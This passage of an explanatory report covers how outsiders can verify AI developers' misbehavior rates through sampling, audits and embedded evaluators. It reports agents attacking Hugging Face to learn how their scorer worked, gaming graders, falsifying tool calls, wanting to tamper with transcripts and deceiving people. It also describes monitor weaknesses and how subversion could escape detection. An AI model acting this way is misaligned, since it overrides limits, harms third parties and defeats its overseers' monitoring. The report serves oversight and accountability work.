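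The largest uncertainty comes from the replies that looked safe. If the researcher read 2,000 of them and found no false claims, the rate among them could still be as high as 0.15%, by the rule of three, which would add almost 150 cases per 100,000 replies. Finding none in 20,000 would reduce this to about 15, but at two minutes per reply, the total reading time would rise from about 150 hours to nearly 750. With fairly little work, the researcher could therefore show that OpenAI's figure was too low, but ruling out a far higher rate would take much more.

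The researcher could check whether OpenAI had picked a flattering sample by asking it to number every eligible reply from the same period and then choosing a new million at random. If OpenAI's grader flagged between about 34 and 46 per 100,000 of these, chance could explain the difference from the original 40. A rate of 80 would mean the first sample was not representative or the grader had changed.

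The researcher would not need to request names, account numbers, the user's other conversations, the model's weights or its training data. The tool results usually show whether the model did the work, so OpenAI could also withhold the chain of thought, which it might consider a trade secret. Where the work involved no tools, as when a model claims to have proofread a long document, the researcher could compare the claim with the document. Only counts and error rates would have to leave the secure environment.

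If the researcher requests last month's replies, OpenAI may have deleted some of them by the time the coordinator approves, but requesting a future month would tell OpenAI when it is being watched. One solution is to have OpenAI preserve a random sample from every week of the coming year. The weeks to study would be chosen only after the year had ended, so OpenAI would have to behave well all year to look good in them.

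Even then, the researcher could sample only from the replies that OpenAI had numbered. If the company left some conversations off the list, reading the listed replies would not reveal them.

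## Auditing the reported number

An auditor may still find conversations that a company leaves off its list, because they should also appear in the company's other records. Accounting firms search for missing transactions this way when they check financial statements. In an assurance engagement, they apply similar methods to a published figure outside those statements. The auditor reads records that the public never sees, then publishes an opinion on whether the figure is right. Facebook has had outsiders review its estimate of how much rule-breaking content people see, a figure that closely resembles a misbehavior rate.

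### How an assurance engagement works

The company's management first states in writing how it defines and calculates the figure, and asserts that the result is correct. The auditor then tests the controls, the procedures for preventing and catching errors, such as limits on who can change the counting software.

Next, the auditor traces a sample of entries on the list back to the source records to look for any that the company invented or altered. Tracing source records forward to the list can reveal omissions. The auditor also recomputes the figure from the underlying data.

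Finally, the auditor gives an opinion at a stated level of confidence. Reasonable assurance means the auditor did enough work to be highly confident that the figure contains no material error (one large enough to change a reader's decision). Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor usually concludes only that they noticed no sign of such an error.

### Facebook's estimate of rule-breaking content

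Since 2018, Facebook has regularly published the prevalence of several kinds of rule-breaking content, which is the share of content views in which someone saw a violation. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) explains that the company samples views, has people label the content, and estimates the rate for all views. For hate speech on Facebook in late 2021, the estimate was 0.02% to 0.03% of views.

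Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018 to assess whether its published metrics were accurate and meaningful. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) lists seven members, including experts in law, criminology and economics. The members could question Facebook's engineers and data scientists, and they received confidential descriptions of its methods and detailed breakdowns of its counts. But they had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics, according to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019).

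The group concluded that the metrics were reasonable and similar to those governments use to measure crime. In Facebook's announcement of the findings, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb (2019) says the group also considered the company's checks on its content reviewers well designed, "if executed as described". The group could assess the design, but not whether Facebook had followed it or calculated the published figures correctly.

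Some of its 15 recommendations concerned what the metrics left out. It asked Facebook to publish accuracy rates and to report prevalence as a share of posts as well as views. Facebook replied that measuring prevalence per post would require a separate effort, which it did not consider a priority. Facebook also rejected a suggestion to compare reviewers' judgments with users' own understanding of the rules, because its research suggested that users often did not know or understand them.

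In August 2020, Facebook promised an independent assessment of the numbers themselves, and it later chose the accounting firm EY. EY did its testing between October 2021 and March 2022, according to *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023) by Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY had full access to the data and documents it needed and to dozens of employees. It inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned the people responsible for them.

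EY also tested Meta's controls. Meta (2022) describes one in which the company computed each metric at least twice, using separate software, and investigated any difference above 0.1% before publication. In May 2022, EY gave its opinion, with reasonable assurance, that Meta had fairly stated, in all material respects, that its controls were suitably designed and that it had calculated the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 according to its stated criteria.

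### What EY's opinion left open

EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how Meta identified and labeled violations. If reviewers had mislabeled half the hate speech as acceptable, EY could have recomputed the same misleadingly low prevalence and still given a favorable opinion. Meta could also have lowered the figure by narrowing its definition of hate speech. EY warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring can produce materially different results.

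The opinion also excluded an appendix in which Meta describes its methods. Readers therefore have only Meta's word that at least two people label every sampled item and that the sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views.

EY's opinion covered only one quarter, so it provides no assurance about later figures. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* reports that in May 2024 the company fixed a bug that had added irrelevant data to its prevalence samples. Meta says the fix did not significantly change the results.

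Meta began publishing a measure of accuracy in 2025, six years after the advisory group's report. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is the share of Meta's actions against content that were correct, so it doesn't measure how many violations Meta missed.

### Applying the method to a misbehavior rate

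Suppose a developer hires an auditor to check the same invented rate that the vetted researcher examined: 40 false claims about finished work per 100,000 replies, from 400 flags in a random sample of 1 million. The auditor could check the calculation by:

- comparing the number of eligible replies with a count from a separate system, such as the one that records computing use
- applying the stated exclusions again and counting what each one removes
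- rerunning the program that drew the sample, with the same random seed
- using server records to confirm which model wrote each reply
- running the grader again on some of the replies, to see whether it gives similar labels
- recounting the flags and comparing the result with the published rate

The last step would catch copying errors like the one that Williams and colleagues found in their registered rates.

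Deliberate omissions are much harder to find. Suppose the developer graded all its replies in advance and removed half of those that the grader had flagged. This would halve the reported rate but shorten the list by only 0.02%. An auditor who traced 300 random replies from the servers to the list would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one missing. Raising the chance to 95% would require tracing about 15,000.

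Comparing totals could reveal the gap more easily, but only if the auditor investigated very small differences. Meta's 0.1% threshold is strict for comparing two calculations of the same metric. But if an auditor applied it to the number of replies, the developer could remove every flagged reply without exceeding the threshold. Neither check would work if the developer had deleted the replies from all its systems.

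The auditor could check whether the developer computed the reported figure correctly and could partly check whether the data were complete. An opinion like EY's would not establish whether the definition and grader are sound, or whether the rate supports the developer's safety conclusion.

A developer could let the auditor test the grader by including the grader's sensitivity and specificity in management's assertion. The auditor would then have experts label a sample of replies and use those labels to recompute both figures. OpenAI could make such an assertion because it has already estimated how many deceptive replies its monitor catches and how many of the monitor's flags are correct. But an audit of the grader would not settle whether a missing citation should count as deception.

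### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, including the chain of thought; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
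| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, safety documents; interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, detailed logs, and any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
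| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, and facilities inspected at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote the paper, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but they thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

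AAL-1 would not be enough to check a rate measured in real use, because the auditor can query the model but cannot read its responses to users. AAL-2 is closer to EY's work. The auditor repeats some of the developer's internal evaluations and can detect cherry-picked results. The access listed for AAL-2 includes training and testing logs but not production traffic, so a developer would also have to give the auditor the records behind its rate.

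With those records, AAL-2 could catch honest mistakes and careless work, but it assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor. If outsiders suspect that the developer removed unfavorable replies, they would need AAL-3, under which the auditor can examine any system where copies might remain. They would need AAL-4 only if the developer might falsify the logs or tamper with the auditor's monitoring.

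Even a correct rate can mislead readers about a company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for when an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole company from one part of it. A developer's consumer chatbot could have a low misbehavior rate while its internal agents misbehave far more often. An audit of ChatGPT's rate, for example, would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine a company's internal systems and decision-making as well as its public products.

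### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the requirement applies to large frontier developers, with the same thresholds for revenue and computing operations as California's SB 53. They must have an audit every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

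The auditor must examine whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act focuses on catastrophic risks, so the audit would not necessarily cover a misbehavior rate. It probably would if, for example, the developer had promised in its published safety framework to keep a particular rate below a limit. The public would see only a "high-level summary" of the audit, which the developer must publish within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

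California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither appears to require developers to hire one. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state can recognize expert auditors as independent verification organizations. The state has until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

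SB 813 explicitly allows developers to operate without an audit, and it gives verifiers no right to see logs. But it gives developers some incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

A national agreement is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that on September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives outsiders no legal way to force a company to have its misbehavior rate audited.

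### Competence, payment and standards

Accounting firms may not know enough about AI to audit a misbehavior rate. The problem is greater for checking the grader, which requires judging whether a model's reply was deceptive, than for checking the calculation. EY has already recomputed a similar metric. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors subcontract specialized work and that a new accreditation program certify auditors in particular fields. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also sets competence requirements for auditors. These measures would not immediately create enough qualified people, and Brundage and colleagues regard rapid growth of the profession as a challenge in itself.

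Payment creates a lasting conflict of interest, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Facebook's advisory group received a fixed fee before it wrote its report, so the fee could not depend on the findings. SB 813 lets verifiers accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess but bars them from tying it to the result. Illinois prohibits the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. None of these arrangements prevents an auditor from softening its findings in the hope of being hired again.

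Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies.

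Some advocates of audits could benefit from audit rules. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom, which sponsored an early version of SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. A Fathom employee contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did staff of METR and Apollo Research. Their interest is a good reason for someone else to set the accreditation rules, though it does not invalidate the proposals.

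The lack of standards may be the hardest problem. EY could test Meta's controls against a widely used accounting framework, but it had to test the metrics against criteria that Meta had set. If two AI developers had models that behaved identically but defined deception differently, one could report a rate of 10 per 100,000 replies and the other a rate of 40, and auditors could give both favorable opinions.

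Brundage and colleagues respond that auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. This would let an auditor challenge a definition that was too narrow, but different auditors might produce rates that readers could not compare. SB 813 requires California to consult working groups on standards, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups could agree on common definitions for a few kinds of misbehavior, such as false claims about finished work, and let developers report their own categories separately.

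Any standard would also have to deal with how quickly models change. Meta published EY's opinion four and a half months after the quarter it covered, and 21 months after promising the assessment. OpenAI released GPT-5 and three successors in about seven months, so an opinion on that schedule could describe a model that few people still use. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. A developer could have an auditor examine its measurement system in depth once a year and recompute the rate after each major update.

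## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Auditors mostly check figures that a developer has chosen to publish. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to non-public models, data or staff. They can also look for misbehavior that no published rate covers. Outside testing used to be narrower. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

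That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The programs so far focus on models in training and on agents that the companies use or test internally. Outsiders can therefore learn more from these programs about incident counts and internal agents than about misbehavior rates in users' conversations.

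### METR's report on four companies

Before these promises, the nonprofit METR ran a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026, to assess how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.

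METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

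A few well-documented incidents can show that agents will sometimes break out of a test environment, so these conclusions do not depend on a misbehavior rate.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The public report did not need the companies' approval, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to approve some of its reports.

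However, METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information. If METR published misbehavior rates under that rule, the companies with the worst rates would have the most reason to leave, and readers would not know they had taken part.

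### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack grew out of tests on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Many of the agents given these impossible tasks tried to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scoring program worked.

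OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned only the first two days.

During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the unreleased model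 that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the dataset covered a little over 90%. This check could not reveal agents that misbehaved without using the board. An evaluator could use the same check on a misbehavior rate if the developer kept two separate records of the same runs.

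The transcripts were also not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, an agent had falsified a tool call, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases, and their automated search had missed several of the cases they found by other means.

### When AI agents read the evidence

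Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so three people could not read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

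The investigators caught several errors by the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

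GPT-5.6 Sol was also an unusual choice of analyst, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. A second model from another developer could have checked part of the work, though OpenAI might not have allowed its logs to leave its systems.

The misbehavior rate depended as much on the definition of misbehavior as on the reading of the transcripts. The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

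The attack rate also depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or less than 1% of 90,000. None of these percentages estimates how often OpenAI's agents attack other companies in normal use, because the tests involved hacking, often gave agents impossible tasks and ran without the usual cybersecurity filters.

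OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They therefore had no mandate to check counts such as the more than 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted.

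Before the investigation, METR acknowledged that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators established in considerable detail how this attack unfolded after six days, but only because OpenAI kept extending the visit and supplying more data.

### OpenAI's four assessors

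On November 16, 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord. The assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers.
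- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behavior.

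Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders can count it as a check on OpenAI's figures only if Goodfire publishes evidence that they can assess.

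METR's assignment is the most useful for estimating a rate. OpenAI says METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in training, records of its attempts at tasks, and the results of misalignment monitoring. METR will set its own priorities within those limits. It could draw a random sample of the attempts, grade them by its own definition of misbehavior, and compare its rate with OpenAI's. However, the result would describe only one training run, and a model may behave differently once customers use it.

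In October, METR proposed a method for finding out how badly a developer's agents could plausibly behave. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote that investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal.

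With an employee's access, METR could trace how OpenAI creates and stores its records, then search for missing ones. If METR could only sample the records OpenAI supplied, it could measure how often misbehavior appeared in them but would have to trust that they were complete. METR could also rerun suspicious cases with the simulation tools to see whether the model repeats a failure.

### Testing a reported rate of zero

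Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models, including that they "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This amounts to reporting a misbehavior rate of zero across all internal agent runs in the period. Verifying the claim is much harder than disproving it, which would take only one confirmed attempt.

First, Apollo and OpenAI have to define internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about hiding errors appeared during training, and the Hugging Face attack took place during a test, so neither would contradict the claim if internal use means only work that OpenAI's staff give to agents. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, so a reported zero might also leave out an earlier model with known problems.

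Suppose the period includes 1 million internal runs. If Apollo read 3,000 at random and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 1,000 attempts. Apollo would therefore need an automated monitor that had examined every run, and people to review everything it flagged. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 runs, they would have to review about 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, that would take about 170 hours, which is realistic for six people in four months.

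A monitor can also miss attempts. If it catches each attempt with a fixed probability, the table shows the largest number of attempts that would still have at least a 5% chance of escaping it entirely:

| Share of attempts the monitor catches | Attempts that could all go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 1% | 298 |

If a monitor catches 90% of subversion attempts, a report of zero detected attempts would be strong evidence that subversion was extremely rare or absent. But this assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If a model found one reliable way around the monitor and used it a thousand times, all thousand attempts could go unnoticed.

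Apollo can estimate the monitor's sensitivity by running it on known examples of subversion. If the monitor caught 60 out of 60, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate for similar examples. But real attempts may be less obvious than examples that people have written or provoked. In 2026, outside researchers found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, according to METR and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

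The reported zero therefore depends on another of the four claims, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is already less likely to be incriminating than its predecessor's. If Apollo found that models could plan subversion without revealing it in their reasoning, the absence of flags would be much weaker evidence that no subversion occurred.

The other two claims are that training did not encourage subversion and that strong tests do not elicit it. Evidence for these claims would make a reported misbehavior rate of zero more believable, but it cannot replace the logs of what the models did.

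In the first stage, Apollo will receive the behaviors that OpenAI's monitors flagged. To test the reported count of zero attempts, it would also need samples of unflagged runs, the total number of runs, and a record of any time when monitoring was off. Even with these, it could responsibly report only that it found no attempts in a stated number of runs, with an upper limit on how many it could have missed.

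### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on September 18 that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

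Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly with staff. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that they will be able to report incidents, and that Accenture may work with other developers too. But Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that many details were unsettled and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The $1 billion measures planned capacity, so it doesn't show what Accenture will be free to publish.

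Under a later, more specific agreement, Anthropic in October gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

METR, the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's access system, can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish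 the results.

### What evaluators can publish

The programs differ as much in their publication rules as in their access:

| Program | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Internal models, chains of thought and company information | One-month assessment window | No company approval, but companies could redact their own information or leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
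| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring flags and approved staff | Four months | Two reports, with possible redactions and limits on what staff say |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | No settled standard when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of a risk-assessment team | Began in October 2026 | No company veto, with narrow grounds for redaction |

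Redactions can leave a conclusion intact but remove the evidence for it. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from agents' chains of thought. Citing its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. The published report begins with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers who trust the investigators may find this reassuring, but they can't check the interpretation themselves.

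A separate pilot at OpenAI in July and August had stricter rules. CNA reports that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Apollo's terms are better in this respect. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It might therefore report three attempts at subversion without readers seeing enough of the evidence to decide whether they agree.

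Apollo faces stricter rules on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI's monitoring was off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Readers might then learn that Apollo could not confirm continuous monitoring, but not that an engineer had described a gap.

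There is a reasonable case for this rule, because one employee may be mistaken, while a formal statement commits the company. But if OpenAI attests that its agents completed 1 million internal runs, Apollo can publish that number, and any rate calculated from it will still depend on OpenAI's unverified claim.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule could discourage an engineer who thought the published rate left out incidents from telling the evaluators, because OpenAI would find out.

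### The dispute over independence

Critics mainly object that OpenAI has not given the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which could show when staff first noticed an incident and whether they disagreed about counting it. Both are hard to reconstruct from agent logs.

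Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. A commenter on the post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter also wanted lawmakers to consider requiring such investigations after severe incidents.

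OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for obtaining company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was providing "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise, but he still welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the partners are credible.

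CNA notes that companies also fear evaluators could carry their secrets to competitors. The risk is real because the same evaluators may work at several companies. It is a better reason for supervised laptops and limits on publishing technical details than for control over which employees evaluators can meet. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect, and it accepted much broader terms with METR.

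Another problem is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it says that funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture, whose business includes helping companies adopt AI, would not meet the first condition if it did other significant business with Anthropic.

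According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might still be bought has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

METR accepts free model access and computing credits but no payment for its assessments. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on companies to grant it access again. It acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected how it designed its four-company report and how hard it resisted redactions. Wijk and colleagues likewise worried that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.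 A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure.

### How inside access could improve a rate

An embedded evaluator can find errors that outsiders can't detect from a published rate alone. The evaluator could read the sampling program to see whether it skipped certain customers or failed on certain days. They could also check earlier versions of the grader's instructions to see whether staff narrowed the definition of misbehavior after seeing the first results, and ask an engineer why a category of misbehavior disappeared.

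Inside access can also uncover misbehavior that nobody is measuring. OpenAI has said that its agents used unauthorized message boards during training as early as May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Measured rates of lying about tools or fabricating facts could have stayed flat during those two months. An evaluator who read training logs in May might have noticed the message boards and asked OpenAI to start tracking how often agents used them.

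In a short visit, evaluators can usually find such errors but not establish the rate. Suppose misbehavior occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, and a person can check one reply in two minutes. Three evaluators reading for six eight-hour days could check 4,320 replies and would expect to find one or two cases. Six people reading full time for 17 weeks could check about 122,000 replies and would expect to find around 43 cases. Even then, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 25 to 47 per 100,000. Evaluators could check fewer agent runs in the same time, because each takes much longer to read than a chat reply.

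Visiting evaluators could save time by concentrating on suspicious replies or by letting AI agents read everything, but they would then have to measure their own graders' errors. They could study earlier weeks through any logs the company had kept, but they would learn little about the months after they left.

Evaluators who stay at a company can spread the work out. They could draw a new random sample every week, without telling the developer in advance which replies they would read, and keep the same written definition for a year. A single evaluator who spent one day a week reading 240 replies would read about 12,500 in a year, nearly three times as many as the vetted researcher read in the earlier example. Auditing a whole company is a much larger job than checking one rate. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes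 Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR has also struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

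## Analyzing conversations without reading them

Evaluators who work inside a company can read only a small share of its conversations, and the company has to show them users' private messages. Some methods avoid both problems by using software to analyze the conversations. The data stays with the developer, and outsiders see only results, such as a count of flagged replies. A study can cover millions of conversations this way, but outsiders cannot look at examples to check whether the software classified them correctly.

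### Automated summaries

Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the tool that METR and the research labs at Stanford and Oxford used in Anthropic's pilot program. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns raw conversations into short descriptions of groups of similar conversations:

1. A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
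2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and summary.
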